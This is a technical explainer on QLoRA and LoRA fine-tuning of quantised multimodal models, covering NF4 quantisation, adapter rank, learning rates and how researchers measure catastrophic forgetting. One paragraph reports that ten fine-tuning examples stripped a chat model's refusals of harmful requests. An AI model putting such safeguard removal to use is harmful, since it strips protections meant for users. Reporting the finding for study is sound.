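# QLoRA fine-tuning of quantised multimodal models and catastrophic forgetting

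## Multimodal models, fine-tuning and forgetting

QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network on modest hardware. It stores the network's original weights in 4 bits each, keeps them frozen, and trains only a small set of extra matrices added beside them. Developers apply it to language models and to multimodal models, which here means models that take images and text and produce text (a few also produce images). The extra matrices change what the whole network computes, so the model can fail at tasks it used to handle even though its original weights stay the same. How often and how badly this happens is an empirical question that is hard to answer for quantised multimodal models, because most of the measurements come from unquantised models or from models that handle only text.

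### From a photograph to an answer

*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a model that answers questions about images: a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder.

The vision encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model from 2023, the encoder turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). The projector then converts these vectors to the width the language decoder takes as input. The first LLaVA used a single matrix for this; *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports better results from a small two-layer network. A tokeniser splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector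 for each. The decoder receives the 576 vectors from the photograph and perhaps a dozen from the question as one sequence, and applies the same matrices to both. Training on one kind of input can therefore change how the model handles the other.

The decoder is a stack of near-identical layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. It multiplies each vector x by three matrices to get a query (x·W_Q), a key (x·W_K) and a value (x·W_V), and then computes

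softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d_k) · V

where d_k is the width of a key. In words: the match between one position's query and the keys of the positions up to and including it decides how much of each value that position receives. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the mixture back to the decoder's width. This is how the vectors of the question can take in what the encoder extracted from the patches that show birds.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately:

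(SiLU(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up)) · W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Zhu and colleagues follow earlier work and interpret W_gate and W_up as detecting patterns, and W_down as using those patterns to make certain output words more likely.

Each block adds its output to its input vector, so the final vector is the initial vector plus every layer's contribution. A final matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model emits a token, say "Five", appends it to the sequence and runs again until the answer is complete. Because the layers' contributions are summed, a change to W_O or W_down in any layer directly affects the final scores.

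That makes seven matrices per layer. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, has 36 layers and a width of 4,096 according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), so its decoder alone has 252 such matrices. Its designers also changed how image information reaches the decoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of image vectors into one, and a mechanism called DeepStack that feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into early decoder layers. The three-part design is still in use. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) enabled two large text-only models, GLM 5.2 and 5.3, to process images by training only a projector of 50 million parameters.

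### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new examples, each with an input and a desired answer. The training loss is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Each training step calculates how the loss depends on each trainable weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many steps, this changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, the technique underlying QLoRA, freezes W and restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices.

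People fine-tune because released models are weak at particular tasks (Zhu and colleagues mention medical images and counting) and because training a new multimodal model can cost millions of dollars and take weeks. But the fine-tuning loss is computed only on the new examples. If a change to W_down in the twentieth layer helps the model count birds but ruins its ability to read charts, the loss does not reflect the damage.

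The released model may already have losses of this kind. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, observe that joining a vision encoder to a language model, as in LLaVA, often makes it significantly worse at purely linguistic tasks than the original language model. The "base model" in a forgetting study is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning being studied, so its scores are a starting point and not necessarily the best those weights ever achieved.

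### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a small network. They trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within one to five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of the old sums correctly. People who learn a second list of word pairs also get worse at recalling the first, but gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise.

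Catastrophic forgetting originally meant a severe loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Papers now also apply the term to drops of a few points.

*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines forgetting in models that take images. Its test, EMT, uses the model as an image classifier. It shows the model a picture, asks for one label from a list, and has GPT-3.5 judge whether the answer matches. Zhai and colleagues first compared released models with their own vision encoders. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the CLIP encoder scored 95.39% and LLaVA-7b, which contains that kind of encoder, scored 56.71%. They call this gap forgetting, which seems too strong a term because LLaVA's training left the encoder frozen, and the encoder had to pick one of ten labels while LLaVA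 could write anything.

Their second experiment does compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaVA on one image set for three epochs (full passes through the data) and tested it on the others, training either the projector alone or the projector together with LoRA (not QLoRA) adapters on the decoder. They also scored many of the outputs a second way, by choosing the permitted label closest to the model's sentence in CLIP's text space. The results depend heavily on the scoring method. In the table, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in a hundred classes.

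| LLaVA-7b | Tested on | GPT-3.5 as judge | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 56.71% | 68.10% |
| LoRA and projector, on MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 61.95% |
| Projector only, on MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 9.26% | 80.87% |
| Before fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | 34.53% | 44.87% |
| LoRA and projector, on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 3.06% | 6.06% |

When asked about a picture of an aeroplane, the model tuned on digits replied "The airplane is 8." The judge reasonably marked this wrong, while closest-label scoring gave credit for "airplane". Answers like this account for most of the apparent fifty-point loss in the second row. In the third row, the model improved under closest-label scoring.

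Tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the model's CIFAR-100 score under both scoring methods, but the model kept some ability to classify unfamiliar images. When shown finer-grained photographs from a third dataset, *mini*Imagenet, it answered with CIFAR-10's ten labels but chose sensibly among them, labelling 94.64% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75.21% of aircraft carriers "ship". On *mini*Imagenet, the judge's score rose from 14.12% to 17.90% while the closest-label score fell from 28.35% to 6.79%, perhaps because the judge sometimes accepted "dog" for a breed.

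EMT is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 2023 models and a narrow kind of training data, and *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that using a low learning rate or training fewer parameters is enough to prevent forgetting on unfamiliar kinds of image. But EMT's results raise a question that recurs in all the later work, which is whether a lower score means the model has lost an ability.

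### What a falling score can mean

After fine-tuning, a model may still have the knowledge it needs but answer in the wrong form. Zhu and colleagues saw this after training the feed-forward matrices of LLaVA-OneVision, an unquantised multimodal model, on counting. When asked to caption a picture, the tuned model produced lines such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across training steps and methods, models that gave more probability to number words while captioning tended to have larger performance losses on unrelated benchmarks (rank correlation 0.84).

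Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model retains knowledge it appears to have forgotten. They trained a text-only model on invented biographies, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves shared no facts, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. The model scored close to 100% when retrained early in the new training and 96% when retrained at the end, which shows that it had kept most of the facts but lost its earlier training in how to answer that sort of question.

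Models also learn to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly in earlier training, so fine-tuning can remove these behaviours too. Zheng and colleagues trained the text model LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, and it went from refusing all harmful requests to refusing none. Training on ten other examples brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

Fine-tuning can also erase knowledge as well as hide it, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in one run. The researchers trained a text-only transformer on two groups of invented facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly and permanently declined. Their explanation is that early fine-tuning shifts all the model's internal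 vectors in one common direction, towards the part of the vocabulary where the new answers lie. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model can no longer read them out. Once the model has learned the new facts, the normalisation steps inside the network cause training to reverse the shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ for each fact accumulate and are not reversed. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared. A single accuracy score taken when recall was lowest would look the same whether the facts were hidden or erased.

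QLoRA can also lower a model's scores through quantisation, which rounds each weight to 4 bits and can make the whole model slightly worse before fine-tuning begins. For example, if a model scores 70% at full precision, 68% after quantisation and 60% after quantisation and fine-tuning, forgetting accounts for eight of the ten lost points and quantisation for two. A study can separate the two effects only if it tests the quantised model before fine-tuning.

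### How researchers measure forgetting

Zhu and colleagues trained models on five skills in a row (naming bird species, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images, telling the time) and tested them on eight general benchmarks that they never trained on. They used three measures. Target learning is the average gain on each skill, measured right after the model trained on it. Forgetting of earlier targets is the change in a skill's score between that moment and the end of the sequence. Held-out forgetting is the change from the base model's score on the eight general benchmarks; negative values mean loss. When they trained the encoder, projector and decoder of LLaVA-OneVision together, unquantised, target learning was +29.9 points, forgetting of earlier targets was −25.9 and held-out forgetting was −27.4. Held-out forgetting matters most to someone who downloads a general-purpose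 model and wants it to remain general-purpose.

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. If ten questions go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore compares answers question by question and counts the two kinds of change separately.

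Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so it needs no test questions. It is the exponential of the average −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used it on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both reads and generates images. Training an unquantised LoRA adapter on Welsh text cut the model's perplexity on unseen Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6. Perplexity is sensitive and does not depend on answer format, but it is hard to tell from a change in perplexity what difference a user would notice in the model's performance on tasks.

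Multiple-choice scores have the opposite fault of looking more solid than they are, because part of every score is luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses then fail (k − 1) times for every time they succeed, so a model with accuracy a, which gets a share 1 − a wrong, must have got (1 − a)/(k − 1) right by luck. Subtracting that leaves

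a_true = (k·a − 1)/(k − 1)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 48% to 40%, the raw score drops by a sixth, but the score corrected for guessing drops by more than a third, from (4 × 0.48 − 1)/3 = 30.7% to (4 × 0.40 − 1)/3 = 20%. Colasurdo and colleagues apply this correction to Janus-Pro-7B before any fine-tuning and get 32.3% on MMLU, a four-option exam of general knowledge, and 75.5% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. The raw POPE score was 87.7%.

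The assumption that a model guesses evenly among the options is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a corrected loss may still reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model retains.

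## How a low-rank adapter changes a model

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation for text-only language models. The usual formula for the correction to a frozen weight matrix W is

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so their product has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. LoRA papers write a layer's input as a column x to the right of the matrix, so the layer computes

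h = Wx + (α/r)·B(Ax)

A reduces the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands those to d. The correction is therefore a weighted sum of B's r columns, so it can change the output in at most r independent directions.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each. LoRA therefore trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. This share grows in proportion to the rank and reaches 12.5% at rank 256.

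### One training step

Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, so h = Wx and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model, as NVIDIA's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* notes.

Each training step works backwards from the loss through the layers. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W: a matrix of the same shape, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises with each weight. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the gradients for the two thin matrices:

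gradient for B = (α/r)·G·Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)·Bᵀ·G

W is not updated, but gradients still pass back through it to the adapters in earlier layers. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero in the first step and only B changes. Both change from the second step on. If A also started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never train.

In the first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate (step size) η, full fine-tuning would change the matrix by −ηG. LoRA changes it by −η(α/r)²·G·AᵀA, which drops any part of the gradient outside the span of A's r random rows. A toy case with a 2 × 2 matrix, r = 1, α = 1, η = 0.1 and A = (0.6, 0.8) shows a side effect. The training input is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is (1, 2).

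| Change in output after one step | Training input (1, 0) | Unrelated input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (−0.10, −0.20) | (0, 0) |
| LoRA, rank 1 | (−0.036, −0.072) | (−0.048, −0.096) |

The two inputs are at right angles, so full fine-tuning on one leaves the output for the other unchanged. But A maps them to 0.6 and 0.8, so any change the adapter makes to one output comes with a proportional change to the other, in the same direction. This example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions and a rank of 1. With a random A of rank 16, the effect on an unrelated input of equal length is typically about a quarter (1/√r) of the effect on the training input, and its sign is random. Real inputs also overlap, so full fine-tuning on some inputs changes the outputs for others too.

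### Rank

An adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change a layer's output, and sets how many parameters it has to store what it learns from the training data. The most systematic test of rank's effect is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It covers text-only models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with ordinary LoRA adapters, not QLoRA. It varies the rank from 1 to 512, tries a range of learning rates at each rank, and compares the results with full fine-tuning on two large datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning.

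High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. The lab accepts the finding of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that adapters lag on very large datasets, but argues that most fine-tuning datasets are small enough for LoRA to match full fine-tuning.

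*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) made 72 paired comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning on nine text models and four commercial datasets, with 5,000 examples per run. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72, but the margins were small, and rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. In a separate sweep on two of the models, raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the average loss per token by 0.006 to 0.010, and raising it from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001.

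Some tasks need a much lower rank. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such a low rank to be enough for every task, and suggested that a task in a language absent from the original training would need a much higher one. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports no benefit from ranks above 4 in its tests on stand-alone vision transformers, the type of network that often serves as a vision encoder.

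Adapters also tend not to use all their available rank. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that the effective rank of trained updates, a measure of how many directions contribute substantially to the change, is far below the configured rank. An adapter with a configured rank of 256 may therefore make a much narrower update than that rank allows.

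### Learning rate and α

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. The company has no good explanation for this. Its attempted derivation gives a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the company's usual α of 32.

The factor seems to be larger in short runs, perhaps around 15. While B is close to zero, changes to A hardly affect the product BA, so the adapter learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with 0.001 as the best LoRA learning rate for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their runs were fairly short and the rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, which may explain some of the disagreement.

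A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce LoRA's accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small text encoder to recognise unsafe prompts. LoRA's accuracy was above 86% at the lower rates tested, 83.6% at the rate chosen in advance and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning was less sensitive to the rate. Many LoRA variants have been presented as improvements on the original, but *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the ones it tested all reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable learning rate. Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning that use one learning rate for both may be misleading for the same reason.

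α multiplies the whole correction, and the division by r keeps early training about the same at every rank. BA is a sum of r products, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. Under Adam, the usual optimiser, these products all have the same expected value after the first step, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average that does not depend on r. Thinking Machines Lab's early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting.

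Doubling either α or the learning rate doubles the size of the first change to the matrix, but doubling the learning rate also makes A move away from its random starting values twice as fast. Hu and colleagues regarded tuning the two as roughly equivalent and left α fixed. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning on two text models, a well-chosen α improved results, while a higher learning rate often made them worse.

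### Which matrices to adapt, and batch size

The developer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters, and many later projects copied them. They also found it better to spread a fixed number of adapter parameters across more than one type of attention matrix. Rank 4 on GPT-3's query and value matrices scored 73.7% on the database task, against 70.4% for rank 8 on the query matrices alone.

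Thinking Machines Lab got better results from adapters on the feed-forward matrices than from adapters on the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only adapters of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The pattern also appeared in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and in reinforcement learning.

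One possible reason is that feed-forward blocks contain most of a model's weights. Early in fine-tuning, how much training on one example changes the model's answer to another depends on how closely their gradients align, and the largest layers contribute most to that alignment. An adapter on every layer roughly reproduces the pattern of full fine-tuning, while an attention-only adapter misses most of it. These experiments used no images, so we cannot tell from them which parts of a multimodal model to adapt.

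LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning when the batch size, the number of examples per training step, is large. Thinking Machines Lab saw this on a 10,000-example subset of the reasoning data. The gap widened as batches grew, and a higher rank did not close it. The gap probably arises because training a product of two matrices behaves differently from training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem is easy to avoid. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, advises an effective batch size below 32.

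### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. In the method tested, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B on harder problems showed nearly identical progress at every rank tested.

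The company had expected this from a count of the information involved. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the desired answer tells the model something. In reinforcement learning, an answer thousands of tokens long earns a single verdict, which carries about one bit if it is simply right or wrong. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

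A rank-1 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices has about 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten times the number of bits to learn. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, which would make the margin wider. For supervised training, a typical loss of about one bit per token gives a rough upper limit on the capacity a dataset could require. That limit assumes the model memorises the dataset word for word, and nobody has a good estimate of how much capacity it needs to learn only the useful part.

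Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the idea much further by fixing the directions of the update in advance and training only a handful of numbers that control how to combine them. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Morris and colleagues note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. If so, training the 13 numbers mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

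An adapter with enough capacity can still fail to train. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the text model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the same learning rate and α at every LoRA rank. Rank 1 scored 79.3% on hard maths problems, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning, a gap well within the variation between runs. Rank 64 scored 73.1%, but rank 128 scored 4.7% and rank 256 scored 2.3%. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 on the same base model when it tuned the learning rate, so the collapse probably came from the combination of settings rather than from high rank itself.

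### Protected weights and unprotected behaviour

After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it. Merging means computing W + (α/r)·BA once and storing the result, which gives an ordinary model that runs at its original speed. Merging into 4-bit weights requires extra care because of rounding. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the same product recovers W, though in practice rounding can leave small errors, which keeping a copy of the original avoids.

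A separate adapter is easier to undo, because switching it off removes the second term of the formula and restores the base model exactly. In QLoRA, the restored model is the 4-bit base model, so any quality lost in quantisation remains lost. Many adapters, one for each task, can also share one copy of the base weights.

Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly only if training changed nothing else. Some LoRA software can also train bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. The model will then differ from the base model even with its adapters off, according to the documentation of MindNLP, an open-source library. In multimodal models, the projector matters more. Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA's projector along with its adapters, so switching off the adapters alone would not have restored the original LLaVA.

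While an adapter is on, it applies a correction to almost every input, not only to those like the training examples. The correction is zero only if the input is orthogonal to all r rows of A, and ordinary inputs almost never are. In a multimodal model, this applies to both image and text vectors.

The changes also build up from layer to layer. An adapter in the first layer alters the input to the second, so the frozen matrices there multiply different numbers from before. By the twentieth layer, W is still the same, but Wx is different because x has changed. Freezing the weights therefore does not protect the model's behaviour. LLaVA answered "The airplane is 8" even though its decoder's original weights were all intact.

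A small adapter can still have a large effect. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 adapter with the GPT-3 query matrix it modified. The update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 6.91, compared with 61.95 for the original matrix. But the original matrix measured only 0.32 along the adapter's four input and output directions. The adapter was more than 20 times as strong in those directions, so it can dominate the result for an input that points along them.

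Fine-tuning settings affect how much a model's behaviour changes. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text encoder, on six classification tasks, with α either fixed at 8 or set to twice the rank. Accuracy on the new tasks was similar, but the models with α fixed at 8 became much worse at predicting text like RoBERTa's original training data. In a separate test at rank 8, accuracy on the new task was also similar across several learning rates, but at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. The original weights stayed frozen in all these LoRA runs.

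## How QLoRA trains on 4-bit weights

LoRA trains few weights, but the frozen ones still have to fit in the GPU's memory, normally at 16 bits each. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) cut the frozen weights to about 4 bits each in *QLoRA* and trained 16-bit adapters on top. Their models handled only text, but the method works on one weight matrix at a time, regardless of what the input vectors represent. Developers can therefore apply it unchanged to the language decoder of a multimodal model.

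### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit code can distinguish 16 numbers, so QLoRA replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed values, after some rescaling. The software splits a matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides each block by its largest absolute value, which puts every weight between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest value of NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat), a list that runs, to three decimals:

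−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The software stores the value's position in this list. It also stores the divisor, or scale, which it needs to reverse the process. The table shows the calculation for a miniature block of four weights with a scale of 0.20.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.20 | Nearest NF4 value | Restored weight | Error |
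|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0796 | 0.0159 | −0.0041 |
| −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.5251 | −0.1050 | −0.0050 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2461 | 0.0492 | −0.0008 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 | 0 |

After dequantisation, the first weight has lost a fifth of its value, while the largest is unchanged because it was scaled to 1, which is on the list. Counting from zero, the stored positions are 8, 2, 10 and 15. Each position takes 4 bits, so the four weights fit in two bytes instead of the eight they needed at 16 bits each.

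Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the last weight in the example were 2.0, the scale would be ten times larger. The first and third weights would round to zero, and the second would come back as −0.18. An outlier could do this to millions of weights if a whole matrix shared one scale, but in a block of 64 it affects at most 63 others.

### Where the 16 values come from

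Trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights of each hidden unit in LLaMA-7B and rejected normality for 7.5% of the units, compared with the roughly 5% they would expect to reject by chance if all were normal. Most weights are therefore close to zero, so evenly spaced values would waste codes on the ends of the range, where there are few weights.

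The aim is for each NF4 value to represent an equal share of the weights, so the values are based on quantiles. The quantile for a probability p is the number below which a share p of the distribution lies. Taken literally, the paper's formula requires a quantile at probability 0 or 1, which is infinite, but the following method reproduces the published values. The positive values come from eight evenly spaced probabilities above 0.5, ending at about 0.968. Dividing each one's normal quantile by the largest, 1.848, gives the NF4 values. For example, the first probability, 0.558, has a quantile of 0.147, which gives 0.147/1.848 ≈ 0.080. The negative values come from seven probabilities in the same way, and the remaining code represents zero exactly. The gap between the two largest values, 0.723 and 1, is more than three times as wide as the gap between 0 and 0.080.

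Dettmers and colleagues called NF4 "information theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, showed that this is not quite right, because dividing by the block's maximum changes the distribution. The larger the block, the larger its maximum tends to be, and the closer the other weights end up to zero. Yoshida also found that NF4 works better than codes that use all their values equally often. Equal use does not minimise rounding error unless the data are evenly spread, as *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) points out. Yoshida's replacement consistently beat NF4 only with larger blocks.

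In practice, NF4 did better than the other 4-bit formats tested. Dettmers and colleagues rounded the weights of text models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, and measured their average perplexity on web text, where lower is better. It was 34.34 with evenly spaced 4-bit integers, 31.07 and 29.48 with two kinds of 4-bit floating-point number, and 27.41 with NF4.

### Double quantisation

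A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bit per weight, an eighth on top of the codes themselves. Double quantisation shrinks this by rounding the scales too. Scales are all positive, so the software first subtracts their mean to centre them on zero. It then takes them in groups of 256, stores each in 8 bits and keeps one 32-bit scale for the group. A group covers 64 × 256 weights, so the cost per weight becomes

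8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bit

Quantising the scales saves about 0.37 bit per weight, or roughly 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the scales shrink from 1,049 kB to 266 kB, while the codes take up 8,389 kB. The scales now contain small errors, so even the largest weight in a block is no longer recovered exactly. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance from this second rounding.

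### Paged optimisers

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. QLoRA trains only the adapters, so these averages take up fairly little memory, but a training run can still briefly exceed the GPU's memory. This usually happens when a long sequence is processed with gradient checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass.

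Paged optimisers move the running averages out of GPU memory when it is full. They use an NVIDIA feature that transfers data automatically between the GPU and the computer's main memory, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. The averages return when the optimiser needs them for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues gave no detailed measurements because paging happens rarely. In their test of a 65-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 16, training was as fast as with an ordinary optimiser, but they did not determine when paging would slow it down.

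These components are still used together. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko, 2026) describes training a text model of about 3 billion parameters with NF4, double quantisation and a paged optimiser that stores its averages in 8 bits.

### One training step

Let Ŵ be the matrix that the software restores from the codes and scales. Each adapted layer computes

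h = Ŵx + (α/r)·B(Ax)

This is the LoRA formula with Ŵ in place of W. On the forward pass, the software restores the scales from 8 bits, looks up the NF4 value for each code, multiplies it by its block's scale and writes the result as a 16-bit number. It then multiplies Ŵ by x, adds the adapter's contribution and discards Ŵ. NF4 is a storage format, and the GPU does the arithmetic in 16 bits. The conversion takes time, so QLoRA usually trains more slowly than 16-bit LoRA.

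On the backward pass, call the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output g. The layer sends back to the one before it

Ŵᵀg + (α/r)·Aᵀ(Bᵀg)

and the software has to restore Ŵ a second time to calculate this. The adapter matrices get gradients by the same rules as in ordinary LoRA, and the optimiser updates them in 16 bits. The software never calculates a gradient for the 4-bit weights.

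Those weights could not easily accumulate small updates anyway, whereas a 16-bit adapter can. In the miniature block, the third weight was dequantised to 0.0492, and the nearest values it could move to are 0.0322 and 0.0676. If an optimiser added 0.0001 and rounded again, the weight would return to 0.0492 every time.

### Whether 4-bit training matches 16-bit training

In the original QLoRA paper, Dettmers and colleagues reported that QLoRA performed on par with full fine-tuning and 16-bit LoRA. They tested it on T5, a family of text models, and scored answers to written tasks by their overlap with reference answers. At 3 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 55.3 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3, or 54.9 when they reran it. At 11 billion, QLoRA scored 60.9, 16-bit LoRA 60.7 and full fine-tuning 62.0.

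The second test compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, using two instruction datasets. Average accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with NF4 and 53.0% with 16-bit weights, though individual runs differed by up to 1.4 points in either direction. The test is also rather insensitive, because fine-tuning raised average accuracy by only about two points from the untuned models' 50.8%. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

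In later tests of supervised fine-tuning, QLoRA mostly matches 16-bit LoRA on text models with a billion parameters or more. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, found QLoRA within about a point of 16-bit LoRA on commonsense questions, and a check on school maths problems gave similar results. The evidence for reinforcement learning is less clear. *QeRL* (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with both methods, and QLoRA matched 16-bit LoRA only on the smaller model. QLoRA can fall further behind 16-bit LoRA on small models, as Nina, Costa and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* with two text encoders that extract answers from a passage. Scores in the table are accuracy, except in the Portuguese test, where they measure the overlap between the chosen and correct passages.

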